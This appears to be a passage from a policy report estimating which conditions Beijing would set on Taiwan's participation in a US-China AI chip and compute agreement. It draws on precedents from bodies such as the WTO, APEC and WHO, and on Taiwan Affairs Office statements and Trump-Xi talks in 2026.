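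Taiwan votes in four of the bodies. It was already a member of the Asian Development Bank and the World Organisation for Animal Health when Beijing joined, while APEC and the WTO have membership categories that don't require statehood. Taiwan got no vote in bodies where China was already a member and the rules had no category for Taiwan.

Beijing approved Taiwan's participation in most of the bodies once, at the start. The only exception is the WHO memorandum, under which it decides again for each expert. Written limits on rank are also less common than one might expect from APEC. For example, Taiwan's finance minister can sit on the development bank's board.

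The order of entry seems to matter less to Beijing than the WTO case suggests. China joined three of the bodies after Taiwan, and in all three Taiwan's name changed when China joined or within a few years. Beijing will apparently accept joining second if it can revise the terms of Taiwan's participation as it joins.

### The likely demands, ranked

The estimates below assume that Washington and Beijing are negotiating an agreement that covers TSMC's plants, and that Beijing has already accepted some role for Taipei. Each percentage is the chance that Beijing would leave the talks rather than drop the demand. These are rough judgements based on a few cases, and the confidence rating reflects how consistent those cases are.

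| Likely demand | Chance that Beijing insists | Confidence | Forecast | Deciding cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No name that implies a state | 95% | High | Fixed | All seven working arrangements |
| No status as a state party | 95% | High | Fixed | Chemical weapons treaty, WHO, Kimberley Process |
| No president or foreign minister at meetings | 85% | Moderate | Fixed | APEC, under both KMT and DPP presidents |
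| No vote for Taiwan | 55% | Low | Uncertain | WHO and Kimberley, against the WTO and the development bank |
| Beijing approves each inspection or expert | 45% | Low | Uncertain | WHO memorandum, against the WTO and the development bank |
| Data from Taiwan's plants goes through Beijing | 40% | Low | Uncertain | Health regulations and ozone treaty, against Kimberley and nuclear inspection |
| Taipei itself accepts the one-China principle | 35% | Low | Uncertain | World Health Assembly and chemical weapons treaty, against APEC in 2026 |
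| The text endorses the one-China principle | 30% | Moderate | Tradable for weaker wording | Animal health resolution of 2007 |
| One particular naming formula | 15% | High | Tradable | Development bank, animal health body |
| No Taiwanese engineers or officials in technical work | 15% | Moderate | Tradable | WHO memorandum, chip officials' meeting |

The top two demands follow from how Beijing describes Taiwan. In its position paper of September 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the question of Taiwan's status was "fundamentally resolved in 1945" and that China's territory has never been divided since. Beijing would contradict that account if it signed a treaty alongside Taipei as a fellow state, and no concession on chips seems large enough to persuade Beijing to do so.

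Beijing is much more flexible about the exact name. It suggested "China-Taiwan" for the development bank and settled for "Taipei, China", and it proposed "Taiwan, China" for the animal health body and got "Chinese Taipei". The Taiwan Affairs Office's 2025 article in China Daily lists four names that Taiwanese institutions use in non-governmental bodies, including the rare "Chinese Taiwan". All four contain "China" or "Chinese", so the flexibility is mostly about where the word goes. The WTO name is the main exception.

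A vote for Taiwan would be harder to get from Beijing than Taiwan's votes in four existing bodies suggest. Beijing did not concede any of those votes after it had settled in as a member. Either Taiwan was already voting when Beijing joined, or Beijing agreed to the terms before its own entry. A chip agreement would resemble APEC in that neither side would have a seat yet, but Beijing would probably be writing the rules, whereas in 1991 it was applying to join a forum that others had founded.

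Whether Beijing would insist on approval and data routing looks uncertain, partly because that depends on how the agreement includes Taiwan. Beijing approves individual Taiwanese experts at WHO, where Taiwan has no seat. It asked for data to go through Beijing under the ozone treaty and the health regulations, which it regards as already covering Taiwan through China's signature. As far as is known, it has made no such demand of the WTO or the Kimberley Process, where Taiwan has its own entry. Both demands would therefore be less likely if negotiators created a category for Taiwan, and almost automatic if they left Taiwan to the territorial clause.

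Negotiators could reuse an existing compromise on the one-China principle, which is to record Beijing's position without adopting it. The animal health body "noted" China's view instead of "recognizing" it, and Taipei says APEC did something similar. Beijing would press for more, but it has accepted such wording before.

### What Beijing says about Taiwan's chips

None of the eight cases involved goods that Beijing badly wanted and Taipei was trying to withhold. Taiwan's chips are now such goods, and Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office commented on them at least five times in or just before the second half of 2026.

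Two of the comments concerned export controls. In June the press reported that Taipei might criminalize exporting AI chips to the mainland without permission. The office's spokesperson, Chen Binhua, replied that Taipei would be abusing judicial measures to disrupt supply chains and violating market principles (Xinhua, *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports*, 2026). In November, when Taipei was considering tighter controls on advanced chips, another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, said that they would obstruct normal business and that attempts to contain the mainland's technology would never halt its progress (Xinhua, *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.*, 2026).

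Two more remarks concerned TSMC's move to the United States. Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026) reported in July that Chen had called the company's American investment the DPP's "token of allegiance" to Washington. On 2 December a reporter asked Zhu about a $22.6 billion plant that TSMC reportedly wanted in Texas. Zhu answered that if outsiders kept draining Taiwan's best industries, Taiwan would inevitably lose high-end chip production, which would hollow out its chip industry, according to China Central Television's *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台” 牺牲台产业利益* (2026).

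The fifth was about China's own export controls. TSMC had reportedly asked suppliers to look for alternatives to mainland rare earths, whose export Beijing restricts. Chen said the reports were wrong and that Beijing's rules were meant to "regulate exports", not prohibit them (Global Times, *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*, 2026). Beijing therefore does not object to export licensing in principle.

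In these reports the spokespeople attack the purpose and effects of Taipei's controls. They don't argue that Taipei lacks the authority to license exports, though Beijing's published rules deny its authority over flights to the island. The absence of that argument is mildly encouraging for an agreement that would rely on Taipei's licences, but it is weak evidence. The office was answering questions about trade, and a treaty that cited those licences would raise the legal issue directly.

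The complaints also suggest a demand with no precedent in the table. If a compute agreement required Taipei to refuse sales to Chinese buyers above some limit, Beijing could reasonably ask that Taipei also be required to license sales below it. Beijing seems more likely than not to ask for this, perhaps 60 percent, and might care about it more than about Taiwan's vote. Washington would find it harder to accept than any condition about names, since it would loosen American controls as well.

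How much Beijing wants the chips themselves is debatable. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time. On this account, they would rather accept that Huawei's chips will lag behind Nvidia's for a while than rely on the United States. MacCarthy favours looser export controls and so has an interest in saying that the present ones don't work. Still, if the account is right, Beijing might value the right to buy chips more than the chips themselves, and an offer of chips would win few concessions on Taiwan.

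### The talks with Washington in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. AI and Taiwan both came up, but as separate issues, according to the public record.

China's commerce ministry said the first official AI dialogue under this arrangement took place in September, during the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Xi paid a state visit to the United States a few days later. The results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include a standing AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing on Taiwan.

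The two governments nevertheless described the visit differently. China's foreign ministry mentioned Taiwan, but the White House left it out of its fact sheet (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). Washington's envoy to Beijing said American policy on Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

Beijing calls the AI talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House prefers "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports both names and says that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release, but Beijing's public summary did not mention such checks.

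Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. He also told Trump that the American side should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

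Beijing has evidently been willing to start talks on AI without first settling anything about Taiwan. This was easy because the agenda so far covers AI models and accidents, neither of which requires visiting a factory in Taiwan. If the talks turned to hardware, Beijing would have an obvious opportunity to link the two issues.

Beijing might then direct its demands at Washington instead of Taipei. In the eight cases, it mostly bargained over Taiwan's name, seat or delegates. In a deal between two presidents, it could ask for a change in American policy, such as a statement that Washington opposes Taiwan independence rather than only not supporting it. The table can't be used to predict that kind of demand, which could well matter more to Beijing than who inspects TSMC.

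The setting of the first AI dialogue might help a little, because trade officials have more practice than foreign ministry officials at working with customs territories and company records, and less need to speak publicly about sovereignty. But Beijing could move the subject to another ministry at any time.

### Why the precedents may mislead

Seven of the eight cases ended with Taiwan taking part in some form. The sample is skewed toward agreements because a flat refusal usually leaves no terms to compare. The table omits five cases in which Taiwan is absent: the UN, Interpol, the Montreal Protocol, ICAO after 2013 and the World Health Assembly since 2017. The ranking therefore covers the conditions Beijing would set for an arrangement, but is little help in judging whether it would agree to one. Once the refusals are counted, the chance that Beijing would sign a chip agreement giving Taipei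 a role of its own is probably below half, and 40 percent seems about right while the DPP governs.

The sample also doesn't show how far Beijing moved. At the Asian Development Bank, Beijing first demanded Taiwan's expulsion but later accepted Taiwan as a voting member, an outcome CIA analysts had thought very unlikely. So some demands that look fixed at the start of a chip negotiation may be opening bids. The two conditions at 95 percent are the least likely to be, since Beijing never dropped them in any of these negotiations.

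The precedents are also old. The newest text in the table is the 2007 animal health resolution, and in these cases Beijing last let Taiwan into a body where it had no place in 2013, at the ICAO assembly. Since 2016 Beijing has stopped invitations but left existing memberships in place. Its conduct at APEC in 2026 fits that pattern, since it admitted Taiwan's envoy to a forum where Taiwan was already a member. A compute agreement would need a new concession, which Beijing has not given a DPP government for about twenty years. Taipei did get new terms under a DPP president in 2002 and 2005, so a new concession isn't impossible.

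Chips also differ from health in ways that mostly count against Taiwan. In China Daily, the Taiwan Affairs Office presents its approval of experts for WHO meetings as care for the well-being of "Taiwan compatriots". Beijing would find it hard to describe an inventory of AI processors that way. Advanced chips have military uses, and the factories are among the main reasons other governments care what happens to Taiwan, so Beijing might be less willing to help outsiders build a direct relationship with those factories than with the island's hospitals. But Beijing now claims to be defending Taiwan's chip industry against American poaching, and it could present an agreement that kept production on the island as part of that effort.

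Beijing may also prefer to have no Taiwanese participant at all. The AI organization it founded in Shanghai in July 2026 suggests which rules it prefers when it can choose them. Members commit to sovereign equality, and joining will not place unnecessary limits on any country's AI development, according to China Central Television's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The commitment to sovereign equality leaves no obvious place for Taipei, and a chip quota would fit poorly with the promise to avoid unnecessary limits.

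Alternatively, Beijing could sign for Taiwan and claim to answer for the island's plants, as it did with the health regulations. It would very likely at least open with this offer, which requires no concession and leaves others to object. It is less clear whether Beijing would hold to it. It partly gave way under the health regulations, but only after the KMT had returned to office.

### Beijing's reasons to compromise

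However, Beijing would have a reason to compromise on an AI compute agreement that it lacked in the health and diamond cases. American companies buy most of the AI chips that TSMC makes, so a cap on new chips would restrain China's main rivals. Beijing could not check that they were keeping to the cap without figures from Taiwan, and it would be asking for inspections that only Taipei can arrange. Loans from the Asian Development Bank gave Beijing a similar reason to compromise in 1986.

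Beijing's interest in a cap depends on where it stands when talks begin. A country that is behind benefits from limits on the leader only if they do not also keep it behind. China is adding computing capacity quickly. What Xinhua calls its "smart computing power" grew 146 percent in the year to the end of September. Beijing might therefore welcome a limit on the best foreign chips but resist one on its own production. Washington would be unlikely to accept that combination.

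Washington has its own leverage. It can threaten to leave the agreement, offer to relax export controls, or build the agreement with its allies and invite China later. At the Asian Development Bank, a credible threat to withhold money protected Taiwan's seat. In 2024 and 2025, the United States also publicly insisted on Taiwan's equal participation at the APEC summit, which probably helped. But Washington would have to want Taiwan's participation enough to use this leverage for it, and a president who could get the figures directly from TSMC might not bother.

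Taipei's leverage comes from its chip factories. In November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung called Taiwan "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. The State Department responded by praising trade with Taiwan and TSMC's spending in the United States, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). That month, the department listed 25 signatories to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, and put Taiwan in its own category, "Non-Signatory Participant". Taiwan had backed the group's principles in a joint statement with Washington in January.

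Taiwan's partners thus do not treat it as a state party even where Beijing has no say. They would give up fairly little by accepting Beijing's two firmest demands, that Taiwan have no state name and no status as a state party.

Taiwan's leverage may also shrink. By July 2026, TSMC had announced $265 billion of investment in the United States, and Taipei had approved $44 billion for the company's American subsidiary. Most of the investment is therefore still to come, and Taipei has some control over its pace. As plants open in Arizona and perhaps Texas, Washington will be able to count more of the chips on its own soil. An agreement reached in the next few years would need Taipei's cooperation more than one reached in the 2030s, so Beijing may see some advantage in waiting.

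### Terms that Taipei would reject

Taipei could also block an agreement, since it would have to license the exports and open its plants to inspection. Its past conduct is a slightly misleading guide to what it would refuse. At the Asian Development Bank and the World Organisation for Animal Health, it denounced the terms but kept its seat, which it could do because neither body needed its signature. A compute agreement would require Taipei to actively accept duties, and it may be unable to sign a text containing a name it dislikes, even if it can sit under that name elsewhere.

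Some of its limits are nevertheless fairly clear:

- **Wording about sovereignty.** Taipei has lived with "Chinese Taipei" for over forty years, so that name is safe. "Taiwan, Province of China" in the text would almost certainly end the talks. So would "non-sovereign", which it refused in 2007 even while accepting the new name. Since the missed WTO conference Taipei has been readier to attend under protest, but that concerns visas and entry forms, and a treaty is harder to treat as somebody else's clerical error.
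- **The one-China principle.** The DPP will not endorse it. A KMT government might accept the 1992 Consensus, and Beijing could decide to wait for one. Even then, Taipei would need wording that the next DPP government could tolerate, or the arrangement might fail at the following election.
- **Production records.** No government in Taipei is likely to send TSMC's customer lists to Beijing, or to let Chinese officials walk through its most advanced plants. This limit has more to do with security and trade secrets than with status, so a change of party would probably not move it much.
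- **Terms it has not read.** In 2005 Taipei put up with a memorandum whose text it never saw. The stakes were a few seats at technical meetings. With chips, its own officials would have to enforce the rules on the island's most important company, and its legislature, which has frozen money for the development bank over a name, would want to see the contract.

The last of these worries has grown with the summits. After the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Taiwanese scholars described the delegation's visit as smooth but limited, EconoTimes reported. Chang Teng-chi of National Taiwan University said more bluntly that "form was substance, and substance was hollow." Another scholar, Tzeng Wei-feng, said the meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had smaller countries worrying that great powers would settle matters affecting them in their absence. Taiwan took part in APEC but not in that meeting, and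 a chip deal would probably be worked out in a similar meeting without it.

Taipei may also dislike the idea of any agreement. Lin's article describes a race with China that the United States must win with Taiwan's help. An agreement that limits chips would require Taiwan to cap its leading industry for the sake of a truce with the government that claims its territory. Taipei would want something substantial in return, such as a guaranteed share of production or a firmer American commitment to its security, but Beijing would object strongly to the security commitment.

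Beijing's fixed conditions and Taipei's limits leave some room for agreement. Since the 1980s, Taipei has never made taking part in any of these bodies conditional on the text recognizing Taiwan as a state, and both sides already use the name "Chinese Taipei". They conflict over who receives the records and who approves the inspectors. If Beijing insisted on either role, Taipei would refuse, and the negotiators would have to fall back on a separate arrangement between Washington, Taipei and TSMC that Beijing could check only through someone it trusted.
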